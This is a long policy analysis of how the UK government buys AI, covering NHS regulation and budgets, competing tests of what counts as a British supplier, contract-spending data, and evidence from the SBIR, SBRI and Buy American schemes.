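Medical device rules would hold up many products even if every hospital were free to choose a British supplier. AI that helps to diagnose or treat patients usually counts as a medical device, so its maker has to meet these safety rules before selling it. The rules suit a scanner better than software that changes every few months.

In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. The aim is to rely less on a single approval and more on monitoring products throughout their use, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. The regulator, the MHRA, also opened a third phase of its AI Airlock, in which companies test products and the regulator tests new ways of overseeing them.

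This should make it easier to improve a product that is already on sale. But monitoring costs money for as long as the product is in use, and that will be a heavier burden for a company with eight staff than for a multinational.

Clinical evidence takes even longer to gather. Under the June guidance, buyers can ask for real-world data on how a product affects the length of hospital stays, readmissions or the speed of treatment. A start-up without NHS customers will struggle to provide this data, just as it struggles to show a track record. The £8.1 million for pilots directly addresses this problem, and the average of £1.35 million per technology should pay for serious studies.

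Buyers need better evidence than suppliers and ministers often give them, and the government's figures for the X-ray tools are an example. Officials reported that radiologists using the tools took an average of four days to analyse scans, "compared to eight days for the most complex cases previously". The average for scans in general would be lower than the figure for the most complex ones even if the software did nothing. Ian Murray, then a digital minister, spoke of patients getting an answer "in four days instead of eight". The tools may well save time, but this comparison cannot establish how much.

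Local budgets are a less obvious obstacle. Suppose a note-taking assistant costs a trust £200,000 a year and saves its doctors 4,000 hours, worth £240,000 at £60 an hour. The time saved is worth £40,000 more than the assistant costs, but the trust still employs the doctors, so its pay bill stays the same and it has to find the £200,000 elsewhere. The doctors can see more patients, which is the point of the purchase, but that helps the trust's budget only if it is paid for treating them or can spend less on overtime and agency staff. The June guidance lets suppliers claim credit for "released capacity", which improves their score but doesn't give the trust any cash.

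National funding avoids this problem temporarily, but if the X-ray money stops in 2029, trusts will have to pay for the licences themselves or give up the tools. A central budget like the one planned for the HealthStore would be a more lasting solution, provided it covers renewals.

Old IT slows the introduction of AI tools in the NHS. A tool that drafts discharge letters has to read the patient's record and save the finished letter in the right place. Trusts keep their records in different systems, so the tool's supplier may have to build and test a new connection for each system. NHS buyers can award marks for working well with other systems, which is sensible but favours companies that have already connected to many of them.

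The Health Bill could reduce this work. According to the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?*, the bill would let the health secretary compel every part of the NHS, including GPs, to hand over data for a single patient record. If suppliers could connect to that record, they would need fewer separate links to hospital systems. The Nuffield Trust warned that the public would lose trust in the record without enough safeguards on sharing data with researchers. Patients have already been opting out of data sharing because of Palantir, and a British company training or testing its software on NHS records would have to do so without their data.

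## Which firms count as British, and how much of the spending reaches them

The government wants to buy from British companies but does not appear to have settled what a British company is. Its statements rely on several tests, which give very different results. The Ministry of Defence counts suppliers based in the UK and puts their share of its spending at 85 per cent. If the test is ultimate ownership instead, British companies have won about 42 per cent of the money in public AI contracts since 2018.

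### Five tests of a British supplier

- **British-founded.** In June, *Government procurement to prioritise national security* credited "British founded-firms" with £5 billion of new contracts. This test rewards Britain's record of starting companies, but a founder can sell up and move abroad without affecting the result.
- **UK-headquartered.** An MP used this test in March to ask ministers about AI contracts. It is meant to keep senior managers and their decisions in Britain, and usually some of the tax.
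- **UK-registered.** The Sovereign AI research scheme is for "British AI companies", in Sovereign AI's words, but its rules ask for registration in the UK and AI built there. Registration gives the government a company it can tax and sue in Britain. Anyone can register one online within days.
- **UK-based.** The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2025) promises to direct more spending to "UK-based businesses", to create skilled jobs and preserve the forces' "operational independence". The June guidance on the national security exemption uses the same phrase.
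- **Work carried out in the UK.** The environment department, Defra, is using the exemption to let only UK shipyards build a new fisheries research vessel, according to the Cabinet Office's *Measures to rewire the state* (2026). The aim is to keep shipbuilding capacity that the country might need in a crisis, and a foreign-owned yard in Britain could provide it.

Politicians move between these tests without saying so. In the Commons in the spring, Reeves answered a question from the Labour MP Leigh Ingham by saying she wanted more public money "to be spent here in Britain", which is a test of where the work is done. Ingham then included GE Vernova, an American company with factories in Stafford, among "British employers" (Beyond the Vote's *Government Procurement*). But Eastern Eye reported that when Reeves wrote to cabinet colleagues urging them to "buy British", she complained that contracts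 were going to overseas companies.

"UK-based" is the least clear of the five. Make UK's *Procurement Policy* (2026), a briefing from the manufacturers' trade body, says the government relies on registration at Companies House, the official company register. Registration does not distinguish a company with laboratories and factories in Britain from one with a small office. Make UK gives the example of a Northern Ireland textile company that won about £77 million of work on British combat clothing and then outsourced it to Chinese weavers. Make UK wants a definition that also considers jobs, manufacturing, research, tax and intellectual property, and mentions a suggestion to rate foreign companies bronze, silver or gold for their investment in Britain. Such a definition would suit its members, since many factories in Britain have foreign owners, but it would also give buyers more information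 than registration does.

The trade union Prospect says it is working with the government and industry to define a "sovereign" defence company. The data firm Tussell expects a "redefinition of domestic suppliers" in 2027.

### Five hard cases

| Company | British-founded | Headquarters | UK-registered | Work in Britain | British-owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | London, with a Californian parent | Yes | Much of it | No |
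| Arm, a chip designer | Yes | Cambridge | Yes | Much of it | No, mostly Japanese |
| British subsidiary of Helsing, a military AI company | No | German parent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Palantir's UK company | No | American parent | Yes | Yes | No |
| A British start-up whose product runs an American AI model | Yes | Britain | Yes | Yes, except the model | Yes |

All five are registered in the UK, so registration barely helps in choosing between them. If ministers mainly want jobs, Palantir's UK company may provide more of them than a start-up with eight staff. If they want profits and intellectual property to stay in Britain, ownership matters more. DeepMind's researchers work in London, but Google decides which products use their discoveries and keeps most of the profit.

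The start-up best illustrates the problem of control in a crisis. Suppose it sells the health department a tool that sends each request to a model on an American company's computers. The start-up passes every test in the table, but if the US government ordered American companies to stop serving the British government, the tool would fail the same day. The tool would keep working if it ran a downloaded model on computers in Britain, as Doubleword's service will. The tests miss this risk because they apply to the company that signs the contract and not to what that company buys. Arondite's harness is an attempt to deal with this dependence on suppliers.

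In *The unhelpful nationalism of 'Buy British' in defence*, Jenkinson (2026) objects to using a company's place of registration to measure sovereignty. He accepts that buying homegrown products may work in healthcare, but thinks cooperation with NATO is too important for it to work in defence. The ministry's own strategy offers some support for his objection. One of its success stories is a £1.6 billion order of air defence missiles for Ukraine, which Thales, a French company, is making in Belfast. Britain would gain little by treating that factory as foreign, because the order supports hundreds of existing jobs and will triple the factory's capacity.

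A factory in Belfast or Plymouth may still need parts, software updates or permission from an owner in Paris or Munich. A buyer would learn more by asking who can withdraw the product, who can legally demand its data, and who could maintain it if the supplier left than by asking where the factory is. By those criteria, a German company's British subsidiary will sometimes be a better choice than a British reseller of American software.

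### When a supported company is sold abroad

A start-up that counts as British by every test when it wins a contract can fail the ownership test a year later if a foreign company buys it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after its founding. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought Arm in 2016.

Whether the contract was still worthwhile depends on its purpose. The jobs may survive a sale. DeepMind is still in London, and SoftBank made a legally binding promise to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British workforce within five years. The founders and early investors may also put their gains into new British companies. But the new owner controls the technology, so a government that paid for research to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers could end up buying the result from one.

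The main safeguard is the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Anyone buying more than a quarter of a company in certain sectors must notify the government first, and a purchase completed without approval is void. The sectors include defence and some uses of AI, such as tracking people and objects. Ministers can also examine deals outside those sectors, including sales and licences of technology. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

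The Act deals with threats to national security, so ministers cannot use it simply to keep jobs, tax or a promising company in Britain. They would find it hard to argue that an American purchase of a company that drafts hospital letters threatened national security, especially while the NHS uses software from Palantir, which is also American. Screening also does not cover a company that keeps its owners but gradually moves its engineers to California.

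Contract terms can help, but they mostly protect the buyer. The Ministry of Defence's standard condition DEFCON 566 requires a contractor to report a change of control and allows the ministry to end the contract. Ending it would stop payments to the new owner, but the ministry would lose the product and the technology would still be abroad. The government's right to use the results of Sovereign AI research is more useful, provided that right survives a sale and somebody else can maintain the software. The scheme does not appear to require winners to remain British-owned or to repay anything if a foreign company buys them.

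A stricter rule could deter start-ups, because many of their investors expect to make their money by selling to a larger company, and many of the likely buyers are American. A founder might sensibly refuse a £2 million contract that banned selling the company to a foreign buyer. The government could instead ask for repayment, or for a permanent licence and a copy of the software. If Sovereign AI has bought shares in the company rather than research, taxpayers also receive part of the sale price.

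### The £5 billion since March

On 19 June, the same day as the exemption guidance, the government announced that British companies had won £5 billion of contracts since March. The headline points of *Government procurement to prioritise national security* describe the recipients as "British firms", but the text below describes them as "British founded-firms". DeepMind would count as British-founded but might not count as a British firm. The government did not publish a list of the contracts.

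The £5 billion total covers much more than technology, including vehicle recovery on major roads. The government did not give a figure for AI. The same announcement included £1.8 million for AI tutoring tools, which is equal to less than 0.04 per cent of the total.

According to Tussell's data, public bodies awarded about £1.54 billion of AI contracts between January and early October, or roughly £160 million a month. At that rate, they would have awarded about £570 million in the three and a half months from the start of March. If British-owned companies won their usual 42 per cent, they received about £240 million, or 5 per cent of the £5 billion. This estimate is rough, and a single large contract could make it badly wrong, but AI was very probably a small part of the total.

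The government called the £5 billion a "surge" but gave no earlier figure for comparison. *Non-UK defence firms net higher average contract award from MoD* (Thomas, 2025) reported that the Ministry of Defence awarded £17 billion to UK-based suppliers in the year to June 2025. At that rate, the ministry would award £5 billion in three and a half months without any new policy. The comparison is imperfect because the £5 billion is for priority sectors and a UK-based supplier need not be British-founded.

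The defence figures also show how generous the UK-based test is. Over the same year, 174 contracts worth £3 billion went to suppliers outside the UK. In April, ministers told Parliament that UK companies had won 89 per cent of the ministry's contracts since July 2024. UK Defence Journal's *UK firms win 89 percent of defence contracts since July 2024* noted that this measures the number of contracts rather than their value, and that overseas companies win fewer but larger contracts. In October, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence contracts to prioritise British jobs and skills* (2026) put the share of spending at 85 per cent.

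The ministry's Palantir agreement is with Palantir Technologies UK, so a count based on the supplier's address would class it as British. That makes the count a poor measure of whether the ministry is becoming less dependent on American software. The British share by this count also cannot rise by more than 15 points.

The October announcement also introduced offsets for defence. From April 2027, overseas companies that win selected defence contracts of £50 million or more will have to support jobs, factories, suppliers or technology transfer in Britain, potentially up to the full value of the contract. This could bring in a lot of work. Technology transfer could also give Britain some control, but if a company met its obligation by opening a training centre, the ministry would remain just as dependent on its software. The ministry will also have to decide whether an American company's British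 subsidiary counts as overseas.

### What public bodies spend on AI

Tussell's *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) has the best available totals, with 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and 12 October 2026.

| Year | Contracts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 155 | £1.15 billion |
| 2022 | 220 | £124 million |
| 2023 | 258 | £424 million |
| 2024 | 338 | £582 million |
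| 2025 | 520 | £1.18 billion |
| 2026, to October | 554 | £1.54 billion |

The tracker's summary also gives £1.59 billion for 2026. Either figure is already a record. The number of contracts has risen every year, which is better evidence of growth than their value, because a few very large contracts distort the totals. In 2021 the Met Office, the national weather service, gave Microsoft a £1 billion supercomputing contract, almost 90% of that year's total.

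Some of the other large items seem to have little to do with AI. Blackpool Council is listed as a £300 million buyer and Hochtief, a German construction group, as a £300 million supplier, which suggests a single building project. Transport for London and Init, a German maker of bus and rail technology, are both listed at £259 million. Tussell identifies AI contracts by searching titles and descriptions for keywords, and acknowledges that deciding what counts as AI is "highly subjective".

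Tussell sorts suppliers by their ultimate owner's country where it can, and otherwise by the country of their headquarters. British suppliers have won just under £2.2 billion since 2018 and American ones £2.28 billion. Without the Met Office contract, the American total would be about £1.3 billion.

The British total also does not show how much AI start-ups receive. KPMG has won £320 million, EY £146 million and the government-owned National Physical Laboratory £111 million. If Tussell counts the two accountancy firms' British partnerships as British, these three suppliers account for about a quarter of the total.

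Piggott writes that American suppliers were ahead by close to £1 billion a few months ago. The gap is now about £0.1 billion, a change equal to more than half the value of all AI contracts awarded in 2026. The change is more likely to reflect a few very large awards, or corrections to Tussell's records of company ownership, than hundreds of officials choosing British start-ups, though ministers could easily present it as a success for their policy.

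### What ministers told Parliament in March

On 9 March an MP asked for the total value of AI contracts that government departments had awarded since July 2024, and the shares that had gone to companies headquartered inside and outside the UK. Ian Murray replied a week later, the day before the Mais lecture, without giving any figures. According to Parallel Parliament, he referred the MP to the two government websites that publish contracts worth more than £12,000. The notices on those sites name the winning supplier, but the MP would have had to pick out the AI contracts and look up where each company was based.

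Narayan was also asked how many of the science department's AI memorandums of understanding and service agreements were with UK-headquartered companies, but he did not give a number. He listed memorandums, which are statements of cooperation rather than purchases, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic, and said all five had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK" (Parallel Parliament). Only DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, and none of the five is British-owned.

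Narayan did not answer the question, though the reply was a reasonable defence of foreign investment, since OpenAI is making London its largest research centre outside the United States. The government began its campaign without publishing the share of spending that reaches British firms, which it wanted to increase.

### The data that would show whether the policy works

According to Osborne Clarke, central government buyers have had to record in their contract notices since 1 October whether they will use UK-made steel. Notices for AI contracts could similarly record the supplier's ultimate owner, where the development takes place, who owns the results, and which outside models and cloud services the product depends on. These dependencies matter most for security, and the supplier should already know them.

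The planned measures focus on employment. Haigh wants departments to set targets for jobs and skills on major contracts in priority sectors and publish their progress. The targets would show whether a supplier had hired apprentices, but an American company could meet them all.

A fair test of the policy would compare British-owned companies' share of AI contracts before and after June 2026, by both number and value, and report the largest contracts separately so that a single supercomputer contract did not distort the result. It would also count the companies winning their first public contract, then check a few years later whether they had won a second and who owned them. It would measure spending by actual payments, because the value in an award notice is often a maximum.

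The government may not publish notices for contracts awarded under the national security exemption, so the contracts that the June guidance is meant to produce could be missing from Tussell's data. Unless the government publishes at least a yearly total for these contracts, the figures could omit a rise in the British share.

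## What earlier schemes to buy from small or domestic firms achieved

Ministers usually argue for the policy by claiming both that young companies grow faster when the state is an early customer and that the country gains when the state prefers domestic suppliers. Either claim could be true without the other. A government could buy from small companies of any nationality, or only from large British ones. There is good evidence that early contracts can help small companies, but the benefit depends heavily on how the buyer words the competition. The evidence for domestic preference is weaker, and most of it comes from manufacturing.

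### Research contracts from the US Air Force

The idea of buying research from small companies came to Britain from the United States, where Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982. Agencies first give a company a small contract to show that its idea could work, then a larger one for a prototype. The US Air Force used to run only "conventional" competitions, which specified almost exactly what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added "open" competitions alongside them, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

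Winners of such contracts usually do better than losers, but they may have been better companies to start with. To deal with this problem, *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses the Air Force's scores to compare companies just above the award line with those just below it. Evaluators marked each application independently on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the budget determined how many companies won. Companies near the line are therefore very similar except that some got contracts, so the contracts are the likely reason for any later difference between the two groups.

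The study covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award, and followed them until early 2023. It used the whole ranking but gave most weight to companies near the cutoff.

| Outcome after winning a first award | Open competition | Conventional competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later defence contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
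| Chance of venture capital funding | Up 12 points | No positive effect |
| Chance of a patent | Up 8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Chance of further SBIR awards | No effect | Higher, on weak evidence |

The open awards achieved this with about $50,000 over three months, a third of the value of a conventional award. The estimates have wide margins of error, and one of the study's four authors worked for the Air Force, but the difference between the two kinds of competition held up in many checks.

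Howell and colleagues think the open competitions worked because companies could offer the military something it did not know it needed, then show investors that a very large customer was interested. Anduril, a start-up that makes military hardware and software, got its first government contract this way in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023. Conventional competitions tended to produce what critics call "SBIR mills", companies that are good at winning more research awards.

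The effect on defence contracts was just as strong among 507 companies that had previously applied to a conventional competition. Winning an open award raised their chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. This suggests that the effect did not arise only because open competitions attracted younger companies. The effect on venture capital was no longer clear in this group.

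The Ministry of Defence's "unicorn" fund is the British scheme closest to the open model, because it did not set a detailed requirement. Sovereign AI's challenges are narrower, but still much broader than the silver paint example.

The size of Sovereign AI's contracts is more of a concern. The American results are for the small first contract. Winning the second, worth between $300,000 and $2 million, had no measurable effect of its own, and most Sovereign AI contracts will be at least that large. Large contracts may still be useful, because the prospect of a second contract may be part of what makes the first valuable to investors. But the money for one £2 million project could instead fund 50 trials at £40,000 each, which the scheme's £250,000 minimum rules out.

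British companies also have less to gain once they have proved their technology. An American company can then sell to the largest military buyer in the world, while TF RAID has £100 million for four years.

### Britain's Small Business Research Initiative

Britain set up its own version, the Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI), in 2001 and relaunched it in 2008. A public body describes a problem and pays several companies the full cost of developing competing solutions, much as Sovereign AI does now. Public bodies awarded £788 million this way between 2008 and 2020.

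The fullest assessment is Steer Economic Development's *An Evaluation of the Small Business Research Initiative* (2022), commissioned by the public research funder UKRI. It surveyed 237 winners and 425 unsuccessful applicants. An average of three and a half years after the competition, only 31 per cent of the winners said that anyone, including the body that set the problem, had bought the resulting product. The winners reported £139 million of extra turnover, most of which went to a small minority of them.

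The money made projects happen. Sixty per cent of winners said they would not have gone ahead with their projects without it. Companies have a reason to tell a funder this, but 59 per cent of unsuccessful applicants reported that their projects had stopped.

It is less clear that the contracts made the companies grow. Using official business records, the evaluators found that winners increased their headcount by 9.4 per cent more in 2019–20 than similar companies that had not applied. Companies that apply for research contracts are probably more ambitious than those that do not, so some of this growth might have happened anyway. The evaluators wanted to compare winners with applicants that narrowly missed out, as the Air Force study did, but lacked the data.

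They found no clear effect on turnover or productivity, and suggested that such gains might take four or five years to appear. But the earliest winners had had the longest time to benefit, and in several models their productivity grew significantly less than the comparison group's. Some of these models included only about 70 of the earliest winners, so the result may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea of a delayed gain.

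Steer Economic Development nevertheless concluded that SBRI produced between £1.53 and £4.07 of benefit for every £1 it cost. Both figures depend on generous assumptions. The higher one assumes that each winner took on 11 extra staff, or 9.4 per cent of the average winner's 119 employees, and kept them for three years. For a company with eight staff, a 9.4 per cent increase is less than one job. Slightly over half the benefit in the lower figure comes from sales that companies expected to make in future. Without those sales, the same method gives about 73p of benefit for every £1.

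These ratios leave out any benefit to public services, which could be large. The evaluators could not measure it, because most departments had no figures on what the new products had saved or improved.

### How many products the NHS bought

The health service has run its own branch of the programme, SBRI Healthcare, since 2009. Companies could get up to £100,000 for a six-month feasibility study and then up to £1 million for a prototype. In 2016 the research institute RAND Europe surveyed 45 companies that had won awards and 173 that had not. Thirteen of the 45 winners had made sales, according to *The Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI) Healthcare programme* (Lichten, MacLure and colleagues, 2017). These sales totalled £4 million, including £3 million to the NHS. The programme was spending an average of £17.5 million a year at the time.

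PA Consulting's *A review of the benefits of the Small Business Research Initiative* (2019) looked at two of the programme's competitions and found seven products that had reached NHS customers. Many of the products from these competitions were still at an early stage.

According to SBRI Healthcare's *Annual Review 2025-26*, the programme invested more than £182 million between April 2013 and April 2026, and the NHS has bought 176 of the products. One is Dora, an AI system from Ufonia that telephones patients for routine consultations, such as check-ups after cataract surgery. Dora has carried out more than 75,000 consultations and is used in 16 NHS trusts and regions.

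A product counts towards the 176 even if a single hospital bought it once. The companies' revenue over the 13 years was just over £150 million, less than the programme invested. Some of it probably came from abroad, since companies have exported 113 products. Private investors have been much keener than hospitals, putting in £1.26 billion. Other businesses have bought 30 of the companies for a total of £1.62 billion. The programme does not say how many of these buyers were foreign, though the number matters to a government that wants to keep technology in Britain.

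Companies told Lichten and colleagues that the main barriers to selling to the NHS were resistance to new products, complicated procurement, and a lack of money to finish development and get regulatory approval. The programme had made only eight awards for testing finished products in hospitals. It now funds more of these tests, and in July 2025 it helped award £14.4 million to seven late-stage projects for detecting cancer earlier, some of which use AI.

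In both surveys, about 30 per cent of winners had sold something. At that rate, around 20 of the 70 or so companies that the Sovereign AI scheme can afford to support would make a sale. Its contracts are about ten times the size of the average SBRI award, which should produce more finished prototypes, but the companies in these surveys mostly had trouble after the prototype stage. The Treasury says the new scheme offers a route to wider adoption, but SBRI also promised companies a public customer.

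### The cost of Buy American rules

These evaluations compare small companies with each other, not with foreign competitors, so none of them shows whether a government should prefer domestic suppliers. The best estimates of what such a preference costs are for the Buy American Act. The Act normally requires federal agencies buying goods for use in the United States to choose goods that are made there and have at least half of their components, by cost, made there too.

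*The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues, 2024) used records of individual federal contracts to measure how much the US government imports. In 2014 foreign companies supplied about 3 per cent of the government's manufactured goods, compared with about 28 per cent in the economy as a whole. The Buy American Act does not explain the whole difference, because governments tend to buy at home even without a rule. To allow for this, the study looked at what American agencies bought for use in Europe, where the Act does not apply. Its most cautious estimate was that the Act accounted for only about half of the government's extra barrier to imports.

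The study then removed these barriers in a model of the American economy. Between 50,000 and 100,000 manufacturing jobs disappeared, but people were better off overall. The Act therefore cost between $111,500 and $137,700 for each job it kept, counting the loss to everyone in the economy and not just the extra that the government pays its suppliers.

Stricter rules cost more for each job they add. The United States is raising the minimum share of American components to 75 per cent by 2029, which the model predicts will add 41,300 jobs at a cost of between $154,000 and $237,800 each. Industries that make components tend to employ fewer people for each dollar of sales, and more expensive components raise the cost of everything the government buys.

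A government might accept these costs if the protected industries became more productive as they grew. Bombardini and colleagues found that the Act did not target industries where this was likely. They estimated that even rearranging the restrictions to favour those industries as closely as possible would have produced a gain of only $3.69 per person, and the country would have lost 13,700 jobs.

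### From factories to software

The dollar figures do not apply to British AI. The Act does not cover contracts for services, and the model covers manufacturing, where some workers who lose a protected job stop working altogether. An AI engineer is much more likely to find another job. Many British AI start-ups already struggle to recruit, so a government contract may mostly move engineers from one company to another. Job creation is therefore a weaker reason to buy British software than to buy British steel.

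The extra cost of buying from domestic firms could be higher or lower for software than for manufactured goods. Software is expensive to develop but almost free to copy, while each additional manufactured item requires materials and labour. The price of software therefore depends on how many customers share the development cost. If a tool costs £5 million to develop, an American company with 50 customers needs £100,000 from each to cover that cost, while a British company whose only customer is one department needs the full £5 million from it. The British company would no longer have this disadvantage if it found 49 more customers.

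The finding about components probably does apply to software. Requiring the contractor to be British is fairly cheap, because the company can build its product on an American model and rent American computers. Requiring the model, the data centre and the chips to be British as well would cost much more, and for the most advanced chips it would be impossible. But those parts matter most in a crisis, so requiring only a British contractor gives Britain little protection.

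### When a British supplier is worth the extra money

Bombardini and colleagues treated national security separately because they thought it implausible that the United States would remove its restrictions in critical industries. For Britain, resilience is the strongest reason to pay more for a domestic system. Suppose a British system costs £1 million a year more than an American one, and losing the American system would cost the country £50 million. The British system is worth buying if the chance of losing the American one is greater than 2 per cent a year. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but the calculation shows why resilience can justify paying more for a system that runs a power grid but not for one that books meeting rooms, where the loss would be small. The calculation assumes that the British system would keep working in the same crisis.

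Supporters also argue that companies learn by selling. A company's tenth hospital system should be better than its first, and the state may have to buy the early versions before the company can compete. This argument justifies only temporary help, because a company that still needs protection after ten contracts has probably not learned enough. It also depends on repeat purchases, which were SBRI's weakest point.

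A British alternative could also strengthen the government's position in negotiations with foreign suppliers. If competition from a rival led Palantir to cut 5 per cent from its £240.6 million defence contract, the ministry would save £12 million, more than twice the value of the first two Sovereign AI awards. But the threat to switch has to be believable, and officials have already said that replacing Palantir in the NHS could take up to three years. Reserving a contract for British bidders can weaken the government's position, because if only one British company can do the work, it can charge more.

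Several critics on the left think the government has done too little about dependence. Rowlands (2025), in *The UK government and artificial intelligence*, argues that the government's uncritical enthusiasm for AI ties Britain to companies that drain the economy. Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, warn that Labour's approach could reinforce technology monopolies, and call for wider access, independent research and ownership that serves the public. Buying British would meet only part of that demand, since British firms could also hold monopolies. The government would cite projects like Doubleword's, which are meant to let departments choose between models.

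### Doubts about whether the government can deliver

The Institute for Government responded more favourably to the Mais lecture. In *The Good, the Bad and the Unrealistic*, Wilkes welcomed its ambition on AI and the breadth of the plan, which included procurement, but thought it "too early to give a verdict". He warned that Labour was too fond of creating institutions, and that setting up a fund or council for something does not make it happen. Livermore's taskforce does not seem to have been set up, but Sovereign AI has two signed contracts.

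Wilkes was more critical of "securonomics", which he thought hid choices the government would eventually have to face. Reeves had denied being protectionist, then a few sentences later described a policy that "takes an active interest in where things are made". The government's best reply is the June letter to accounting officers, in which the Treasury at least acknowledges a trade-off. But the letter does not specify how much extra a department may pay for a British supplier, so each accounting officer will have to decide.

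*A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* (Critch and Luke, 2025), published in Political Quarterly before the March plan, was harsher. It blamed Britain's fragmented institutions and lack of infrastructure on nearly a decade of "hyperactive incrementalism", in which governments kept launching ambitious AI strategies that were short-term, reactive and poorly evaluated. Critch and Luke's summary for general readers, *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, traced the pattern from Theresa May's AI sector deal through Boris Johnson's national strategy to Rishi Sunak's summit. It also pointed out that Britain has only 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity and that out-of-date IT systems hold most public-sector data.

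The summary does not discuss procurement, but its criticism applies well to it. A defence start-up now has at least five places to apply, and the Sovereign AI scheme's budget has more than doubled since April without a public explanation. On infrastructure, the government's reply is that it has committed to increasing the country's computing capacity twentyfold. On fragmentation, it can say that Burnham has moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and put a taskforce in the prime minister's office. These changes may help, but they are also another reorganisation.

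The charge of poor evaluation is harder to answer. Reviews in 2015 and 2017 criticised the lack of data on SBRI, and Steer Economic Development found in 2022 that nobody had corrected it. Sovereign AI could avoid repeating this at very little cost, because it already assesses applications against published criteria. It could keep the scores of the companies it rejects and, in a few years, compare the near misses with the winners. Seventy contracts are too few for a result as firm as the Air Force's, but the Ministry of Defence could enlarge the sample by including companies that apply to its unicorn fund.
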